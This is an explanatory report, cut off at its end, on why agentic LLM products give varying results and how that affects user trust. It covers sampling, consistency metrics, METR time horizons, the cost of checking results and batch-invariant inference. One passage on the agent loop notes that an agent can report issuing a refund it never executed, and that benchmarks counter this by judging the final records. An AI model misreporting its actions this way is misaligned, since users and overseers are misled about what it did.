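# Nondeterministic model outputs and the reliability of agentic products: why occasional failures weigh heavily in user trust

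## What an agentic product is and where its behaviour can vary

An agentic product is software in which a language model goes beyond answering questions and acts on a user's behalf. It operates other programs to do things like issue refunds, edit code or buy goods. Most ordinary software gives the same output for the same input, bugs included. An agentic product often doesn't, so a request that succeeded yesterday can fail today with no change that the user can see. This property is called nondeterminism. A common view holds that such failures, even when rare, reduce users' trust more than their number would suggest. Testing this empirical claim requires care about what varies from one attempt to the next, because several different faults look the same to the user.

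An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that she wants to return a water bottle. The agent looks up her order and finds that the bottle cost $54.04 and has been delivered. It then checks the shop's written policy, which allows refunds on delivered goods for 30 days. After asking her to confirm, it refunds the money to her card and tells her it has done so. The agent usually gets all of these steps right.

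The bottle and its price come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built from cases like this one. Its retail version has a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, fifteen tools for reading or changing it, a policy document, and a second language model that plays the customer. The tools' code enforces some of the rules. For example, if the agent names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy document, so the outcome depends on how the model applies them.

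### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, according to a University of New Mexico teaching page, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one from that distribution, which engineers call sampling. The model adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

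Temperature is a setting for how random the draw is. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*, and the software divides every score by the temperature *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A small *T* stretches the gaps between the scores and a large one squeezes them. The database company Neo4j gives a worked example in its training glossary, with three candidate words:

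| Temperature | spaceman | toy | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

These figures come from raw scores exactly one unit apart. Changing the temperature changes the words' probabilities but not their ranking. The model picks "friend" about once in eleven draws at a temperature of 1.0, and about once in sixty at 0.5. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the model takes the most probable token every time.

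Developers of current products often can't set the temperature to zero to make an agent less erratic. The programming site Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for every one of the company's models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that code that sets the temperature can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the setting at 1.0, since lower values may cause the model to loop or reason less well. A refund agent built on one of these models therefore samples its outputs, even if the shop would prefer otherwise.

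Most of the draws do no harm. It makes no difference whether the agent writes "I've refunded" or "I have refunded". But a few tokens in every run determine what the agent does, such as the name of the tool to use, the digits of the order number, or the word after "this item is", which could be "eligible" or "outside". An unlikely draw at one of those points changes the course of the run.

### How text turns into actions

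By itself, a language model only produces text and can't open a database. A fairly simple program around the model makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the program OpenAI uses in its coding agent, Codex, and a refund agent can work the same way. The program combines the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If the output is a tool call, the program executes it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model outputs a message for the user.

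For the water bottle, the first pass produces a request to look up the order. The program runs the lookup and appends the record to the prompt. With both the record and the policy in the prompt, the model generates a message asking the customer to confirm. After she says yes, the next pass produces a call to the refund tool with the order number, item number and card, which issues the refund. A last pass produces the closing message. One complete attempt like this is a run, and its sequence of actions is its trajectory.

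Each result stays in the prompt, so an early difference can affect later steps. If the model looks up the wrong order at the start, it reasons about the wrong order from then on. This matters more in long runs, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user, whether or not the message is true. A model can write that it has refunded $54.04 without having called the refund tool. A silent failure is one that the agent reports as a success or that the user doesn't notice. People who design tests for customer-service agents guard against silent failures by ignoring what the agent claims. *CARE* (2026) uses the final state of the business records to judge whether a simulated case reached its goal. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) counts only an executed tool as a decision, so a request isn't treated as approved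 if the agent says it is but never calls the tool.

### Where two runs can part

Suppose the shop runs the water-bottle request twice and gets a refund once and a refusal once. Any of the following could be responsible.

- Sampling: the model drew a different token at a point that mattered.
- Numerical differences in the server. Even at temperature zero, the computed result shifts slightly with the number of other requests in progress, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates, and a slight shift can tip a close choice between two tokens.
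- A new model or a new prompt. Between 22 September and 9 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and once the company retires an old model, requests to it fail, so every product that still uses it has to move.
- Different results from the tools. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated phone calls about payment cards, a lookup can contradict the caller, return several cards or fail outright. The shop's order database can do all of that too.
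- A differently worded request. One customer asks to return the bottle, another wants her money back for it, and the model receives different text.

Strictly speaking, only sampling and the server's arithmetic are sources of nondeterminism, because they can make the same model produce different outputs from the same text. In the other cases, the input or the model has changed. The customer can rarely tell which cause was responsible and may not care, but the shop needs to know what to fix, because adjusting the temperature setting won't help if the order database times out.

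To isolate one cause of variation, researchers have to hold the others constant. Yao and colleagues made their database respond identically whenever an agent takes the same action in the same state, so that only the sampled messages of the agent and the simulated customer differ between trials. *PersonaChatBench* runs the same case with eight different customer personalities and reuses one first reply from the agent in all eight conversations, so that chance variation in that reply can't be mistaken for an effect of personality.

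### Varied wording, varied results, steady errors and rephrasing

Two runs of the refund agent will almost never produce the same sentences, but that variation alone is harmless. Yao and colleagues don't restrict the course of the conversation or what the agent looks up. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of that bottle from that order, refunded to that card, and if its messages contain the right amounts. This check is objective and quick, but its designers point out that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

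Some engineers see an agent's ability to take different paths as a strength. *Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, gives the example of a search for a forgotten graduation date. If the agent can't access the school's records, it can try old emails, then calendar invitations, then photographs, and the date is the same whichever route works. An agent can also rewrite a request that a changed interface has rejected, where a fixed script would just stop. This is a fair argument that not all variation is a defect, but it relies on an example and assumes that the agent reaches its goal. With refunds, the policy is part of the goal, and the shop doesn't want an agent that can't find the delivery date to look for some other reason to approve the refund.

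Variation in the result, however, can have serious consequences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. The consequences it describes are realistic: two customers in the same position get opposite answers, and the airline faces damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

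An agent can be deterministic and still be wrong. Suppose every source of randomness is removed, so that the agent takes the most probable token each time and the server computes identically each time. If the model misreads the shop's policy and counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, it will refuse a customer whose parcel took three weeks to arrive. It will refuse her again tomorrow, along with everyone else whose parcel was slow.

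Rabanser and colleagues measure a task's consistency by running it several times and recording *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. The consistency score is one minus the variance divided by that maximum, which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)². A task that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04, close to the bottom of the scale. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or if all five fail.

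Two agents can both complete 60% of their tasks but differ greatly in consistency. One always succeeds on the same six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, for a consistency of 1. The other succeeds on three runs in five whatever the task, for a consistency of 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the consistent agent because its owner can find the four failing tasks and either fix the failures or send those tasks to a person. That seems right as long as somebody looks for the failures. If nobody does, and refunds for late parcels are among the four, every customer who asks for one will fail to get it. With the inconsistent agent, a customer could ask again and might succeed.

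Sensitivity to rephrasing is easy to mistake for randomness. An agent may handle "cancel my subscription" correctly every time and "end my plan" wrongly every time. Because customers phrase the same request differently, the agent's failures look random across customers, even though it handles each phrasing consistently. A test can detect this fault and distinguish it from sampling randomness only if it includes different phrasings and repeats each one.

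### Accuracy, reliability and trust

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. Consistency is how similar its results are when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Reliability is broader than either, and Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency, robustness (the agent withstands small changes such as a rephrased request or a failed lookup), predictability (users can judge from its stated confidence when it is likely to fail) and safety (its failures are mild).

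Aircraft and reactor engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that they can't calculate this probability for agents, because it requires an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of requests and fixed operating conditions, none of which exist for agents yet. Their scores can be used to compare agents, but not as failure rates.

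Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Reliability therefore still needs attention even as models improve. More consistency is not always better, however. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use.

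Trust is the user's belief that the agent will do what she wants, and researchers measure it with ratings or bets. Reliance is whether she accepts the agent's result, checks it, overrides it or stops delegating. Trust doesn't always determine reliance. A customer who thinks a refund agent is hopeless may use it anyway because the shop offers no other way to get her money back, and a manager who thinks highly of it may still read every tenth conversation because an auditor insists. Lower ratings after a failure are therefore not enough evidence that people stop using the product.

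### Assistance and automation

How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's decisions before they take effect. If the refund agent drafts a decision for a clerk to approve, the product is assistance, and a wrong draft wastes some of the clerk's time. If the agent sends the money itself, the product is automation, and a wrong decision results in a wrong payment. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They also credit human review with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite imperfect reliability. That explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

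Review protects only against the errors that the reviewer catches. A clerk who checks each draft against the policy is a real safeguard, but if the clerk approves two hundred drafts in a morning, the process is close to automation. Many products also combine automatic and reviewed actions. One example policy in Rabanser and colleagues requires a supervisor for refunds above 500 dollars. Under such a rule, the 54.04-dollar refund for the water bottle goes out without review, while a 600-dollar refund waits for a person.

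## The arithmetic of occasional failure

Refunding a water bottle takes an agent only a few steps, but a coding agent can easily take a hundred. Suppose each step goes right with probability *p* and a single wrong step ruins the run. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, and for a hundred steps at 99% each,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that makes one mistake per hundred steps fails almost two thirds of its hundred-step runs. To succeed on 90% of them, it could make only about one mistake per 950 steps.

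The same multiplication applies to a user's history with a product. If an agent completes 98% of its tasks, a customer who delegates 20 tasks to it has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of seeing at least one failure. Over 100 tasks the chance rises to 87%, so most regular users will eventually see a failure even when the failure rate looks small on the company's dashboard.

Both calculations assume that an error at one step or on one task makes the next error neither more nor less likely. The hundred-step figure also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the run succeeds 90% of the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating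 failed actions. People still make many of the repairs, though. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Correlated errors also change the result, usually for the better. Suppose an agent's mistakes come in bunches of ten because one misread order number spoils everything that follows. An average of one mistake per hundred steps then means one bunch per thousand steps, and about 90% of hundred-step runs contain no mistake. Failures can also be concentrated among a few users. If the 2% of failures all fall on one customer in fifty, whose requests the agent never gets right, then 2% of customers meet a failure within 20 tasks, instead of the 33% expected if failures were independent. The average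 is 0.4 failures per customer in both cases, but the affected customers see all 20 of their tasks fail.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

Two measures describe an agent's success over *k* attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with their customer-service test, is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. It suits a refund desk, where every customer's case counts.

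To estimate either one, a tester runs the task *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the successes, *c*:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of each fraction is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *n*. The top is the number of those choices that contain only failures in the left fraction, and only successes in the right one. With six successes in eight runs and *k* = 2, there are 28 pairs. Fifteen of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. One contains two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. The tester then averages each measure over all the tasks.

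The counting formula is correct on average as long as the runs of a task are independent of each other, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would instead give 56% for pass^2, but that rate is only an estimate, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too high an answer on average.

### Two agents with 90% accuracy

A consistent agent and an inconsistent agent can both have 90% accuracy. The consistent agent always fails the same tenth of tasks, while the inconsistent agent fails each task on a tenth of attempts.

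| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| pass@8 | 90% | 99.999999% |

Repeating a task doesn't change the steady agent's result. The erratic agent has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight runs, so on most tasks at least one run fails. However, a user who can recognise a good result and is willing to retry will nearly always get one.

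A customer who brings a different request each time can't tell these agents apart, because both fail her at the same rate. The difference shows only when she or somebody else repeats a task. This matters for the claim that inconsistency damages trust, because many users of an inconsistent product see it fail without ever seeing that it is inconsistent.

Real agents fall in between. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, describes running an agent built on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs were independent, a finding that Zhao credits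 to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Raising an agent's average accuracy to the eighth power therefore makes it look less consistent than it is. It also makes retrying, or voting among several runs, look more useful than it is, since neither helps on tasks the agent always fails.

### The half-life of a long task

METR's main measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then run agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The agent may finish much sooner than the person.

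The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of how success falls with length. In each minute of human working time, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already come. This chance is the hazard, and a constant hazard gives the same curve as radioactive decay:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

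*S*(*t*) is the probability of completing a task of length *t*, and *T*<sub>p</sub> is the horizon for success rate *p*. The 50% horizon works as a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has a one in four chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. Each further nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

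Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents seldom recover from an early mistake. This is the same calculation as the hundred-step one, with minutes in place of steps. Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent of the time, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The second is about a quarter of the first, while Ord's model predicts a third. Ord attributed the difference to noise.

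In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had added a second parameter, *k* (unrelated to the *k* in pass@k), which lets the hazard change during the task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

The half-life model is the case where *k* is 1. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6. When *k* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon.

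METR's figures for later models allow a comparison of the two versions. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from the October 2026 data file. The last two columns apply each formula to METR's 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (METR) | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 95 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 114 min | 54 min |
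| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 232 min | 109 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 124 min | 58 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 110 min | 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 186 min | 336 min | 158 min |

The constant hazard is too optimistic for all six, since each measured 80% horizon is shorter than it predicts. No single row proves much, because the uncertainty is large. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR also reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the 80% figures aren't separate measurements. Still, the error is in the same direction for all six, and the 80% horizons in Kwa and colleagues' original study were also four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, not three times shorter as a constant hazard predicts.

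These models are no longer the newest. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The data don't establish that a falling hazard means an agent becomes safer the further it gets into a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard within each task. In the first hour, 28% of runs fail. Only 22% of the survivors fail in the second hour, because half of the runs on the hard tasks have already failed, compared with 7% of those on the easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that neither METR's type of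 curve nor the two-parameter one, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. On METR's curve, a constant hazard within each task also remains possible whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six models in the table.

Zhao also tested whether a step's difficulty is fixed. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model ran each version eight times and got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway value and asked for the second half as a new task, the error rate fell back to that of a short task.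 Three further experiments, one with a different model, found a similar effect. Chained arithmetic is not agentic work, but the result is a reason not to estimate an agent's reliability on long tasks by multiplying out its error rate on short ones.

The extrapolation to 99% is the weakest part of the model. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, the constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, and *k* = 0.6 gives 37 seconds. Ord calculates that the two-parameter version puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish any, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Human time may also be a poor guide to the difficulty of short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks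 that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. If so, cutting a half-hour job into short pieces may gain less reliability than any of these formulas suggest.

None of this gives a failure rate for a refund agent. Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. They also seem to be shorter in real work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of the company's research tasks that take humans two to four hours. If three hours is typical, a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about 50 minutes. The comparisons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed,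 which lower the success rate at every length. Naam discusses this objection.

### When checking pays

Whether a given failure rate is low enough depends on what a failure costs and what it costs to look for one. Let *q* be the probability that a result is wrong, *L* the loss that catching the error would prevent, and *c* the cost of checking one result. Without a check the user loses *qL* on average, so she should check every result as long as

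$$qL > c$$

If the shop's clerk costs $30 an hour and needs one minute to check a refund, *c* is 50 cents. A wrong decision on the water bottle costs the shop about $54. Correcting it takes eight minutes of the clerk's time, or $4, so a check that catches the mistake saves about $50. The break-even failure rate is 0.50/50, or 1%.

Now suppose the agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 2%. The average loss from an unchecked refund falls from $5 to $1, but that is still more than the 50 cents a check costs, so the clerk should keep checking every refund. The improvement saves 32 cents per refund because the clerk corrects two refunds in a hundred instead of ten, but it doesn't reduce the amount of checking. Once the failure rate drops below 1%, the clerk can stop checking altogether.

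This is one reason occasional failures could weigh heavily even if users aren't overreacting. An agent that has become five times better may still fail too often for a user to reasonably stop checking every result. If she mainly hoped to save the time she spends checking, the product is worth little more to her than before.

The break-even failure rate falls as the stakes rise. It is about one in 1,200 for a $600 refund and one in ten for a $9 item, where a check could save $5. A shop whose agent fails 2% of the time should therefore check only the refunds where a mistake would cost more than about $29. Rules that send large refunds to a supervisor follow the same logic. If a tired clerk catches only half of the errors, a check is worth half as much and the break-even rate for the water bottle doubles to 2%, so the shop has less reason to check and loses more money either way.

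Predicting failures changes the calculation more than a moderate gain in accuracy does. Suppose the agent still fails on 20 refunds in 1,000, but marks 100 refunds as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 failures. The failure rate in the doubtful group is 18%, so checking those refunds is clearly worthwhile. In the other 900 it is about 0.2%, well under the threshold.

| Policy for 1,000 refunds | Checks | Corrections | Uncaught errors | Total |
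|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | $0 | $0 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| Check all | $500 | $80 | $0 | $580 |
| Check the 100 doubtful ones | $50 | $72 | $108 | $230 |

The agent is 98% accurate in every row, so the savings come from discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates good runs from bad ones. If the agent marked 100 refunds at random, the marked and unmarked groups would both fail 2% of the time, and the clerk would have to check everything again. This favours the steady agent, because its failures are easier to foresee than the erratic agent's.

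### How many runs show a low failure rate

To use the threshold, the shop has to know *q*, and low failure rates take a lot of evidence to establish. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below *q* once that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

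A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one run fails, the first figure rises to about 470. Comparing two versions takes even more runs. A tester needs roughly 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that an update has cut the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

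A single user never gets near these numbers. Twenty tasks in a row without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, so a customer who relies on an agent after a good month may have much weaker evidence than she thinks. The agent's first failure after such a streak doesn't prove that the product has got worse. Standard tests have the same problem with individual tasks. METR runs each task six times, and six successes still allow a failure rate of up to 39% on that task.

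The runs also have to cover the different requests users make. Three hundred runs of the water-bottle refund don't show how the agent handles late parcels. Running 30 different requests ten times each also makes 300 runs, but if the agent is consistent, all ten runs of a request have the same result, so together they provide only as much evidence as 30 runs. Thirty successes are enough to put the failure rate below about 10%, but not below 1%.

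The shop could stop checking $600 refunds only if the agent's failure rate were below one in 1,200. Showing that would take about 3,600 varied refunds without an error. Checking them at 50 cents each costs $1,800. A large retailer can easily afford this, but it may have to pay again whenever the model behind the agent changes, because the earlier runs tested the old model.

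## Controlled tests of why identical requests get different answers

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where a model takes the most probable token every time and so should produce the same text. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT wrote different programs for the same task at this setting. At the time, some people blamed the design of the model and others blamed unreliable calculations on GPUs, the chips that run most language models. Later experiments point to rounding, combined with the way a server shares its chips among users.

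### Sums that depend on their order

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,234 again, so the total is also rounded to 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

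Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps fewer than three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 otherwise. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

A model adds up thousands of products to compute the score of each candidate token. A rounding difference usually doesn't change which token scores highest, but it can when two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded one case in which a model on one hardware set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, with the same prompt and text so far, the model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

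### What changes the order

When Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. They argued that the usual explanation for differing answers was mostly wrong. According to that explanation, each of a GPU's many cores adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, depends on which core is fastest. They accept that rounding matters but not that cores race each other. Programmers have removed nearly all such races from the code that generates text, because other ways of combining the cores' work barely slow it down. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests twice, it computes exactly the same results.

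However, a user controls only one of those requests. Servers process many requests together in a batch because it is much more efficient. In a test in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), adding an eleventh request to a batch of ten raised the server's total output from 845 to 931 tokens a second. Batch size also affects how the server divides the work. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute a request's sum from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts.

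With the three-digit computer, one core working alone on a busy server gets 1,230. On a quiet server, one core might take the 1,230 while another adds the two fours, and the total rounds to 1,240. Neither calculation involves chance. The result looks random to the user only because she can't see how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines points out that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

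They quote a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of the mistaken explanation. The criticism doesn't undermine Yuan and colleagues' measurements, which fit the newer explanation equally well because they compared different batch sizes and hardware.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) also reports differences that may not be due to chance. In its test of tool-using agents at temperature zero, only 100 of 180 pairs of identical prompts produced identical output. In the other pairs, one agent might leave out the formatting of a tool call or reach the same tools by a different route. But when the researchers repeated one complete set of 80 runs, all 80 produced the same output as before, even with different GPU software. They suggest that the output may depend on a prompt's position in a series of runs, though they didn't establish the cause.

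### Making the sums independent of the batch

Software is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch. To achieve this, Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in a model that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. Ordinary software gives each list to one core, but splits lists across cores when there are more cores than lists. The fix is to keep every list on one core. This leaves some cores idle in a small batch, but small batches run quickly anyway.

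Matrix multiplication normally divides its output into tiles and gives each core a tile. For a small batch, fast software may split individual sums or switch to a chip instruction that adds in a different order. Thinking Machines avoided these changes by using one tile size and one instruction for every batch, which reduced speed by about 20%. Gond and colleagues found a much larger loss on one of the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, where the Thinking Machines code peaked at 194 trillion operations a second, against 527 trillion for the standard code.

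Attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, is the hardest of the three because the sum runs over all the earlier text. The server stores its results for that text in a cache. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. The two groups need five blocks if the server processes them separately but only four if it processes them together, so the numbers in the sum get grouped differently. Thinking Machines therefore put the new tokens into the cache before the sum begins.

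The software also has to split long texts between cores. The ordinary version splits a text evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the chip busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size, for example at 256 tokens, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

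To test the new code, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model. The temperature was zero and each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. With ordinary code, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged from each other later, since the other eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts. With the batch-invariant code, all 1,000 texts were identical.

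This is strong evidence about the cause, because the team changed only the code and the variation disappeared. It provides little evidence about harm. Both versions of the birthplace are true, since Queens is part of New York City, and nobody scored the rest of the text.

The team measured the slowdown from deterministic software on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Producing 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Better attention code reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the ordinary software.

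### How far task scores move

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the answers change as well as the wording. Five models, all now old, were given eight sets of multiple-choice questions: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature zero. On some tasks, the best of the ten runs scored up to 15 percentage points higher than the worst.

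The variation depended heavily on the task. On simple logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times for 99.6% of the questions, although it used identical wording for only 37%. On 100 college mathematics questions, it chose the same answer all ten times for only half. It answered 88 of the 100 correctly at least once (a pass@10 of 88%) and 44 correctly every time (a pass^10 of 44%).

Most of this variation probably comes from how providers run the models. When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, its output was deterministic. However, they couldn't inspect the commercial servers. They also used fixed rules to extract the chosen answer from the text, so they may have counted some formatting changes as different answers.

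Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero on hardware they controlled, testing every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, twelve set-ups in all. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics test, had a standard deviation across the twelve set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

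The 9-point figure comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On MATH500, a longer test, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its outputs differed somewhere between set-ups. In FP32, only 2.2% differed. Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues also built a version that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged.

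In the study closest to a customer's situation, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, varied only how busy the server was. They gave two open models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once.

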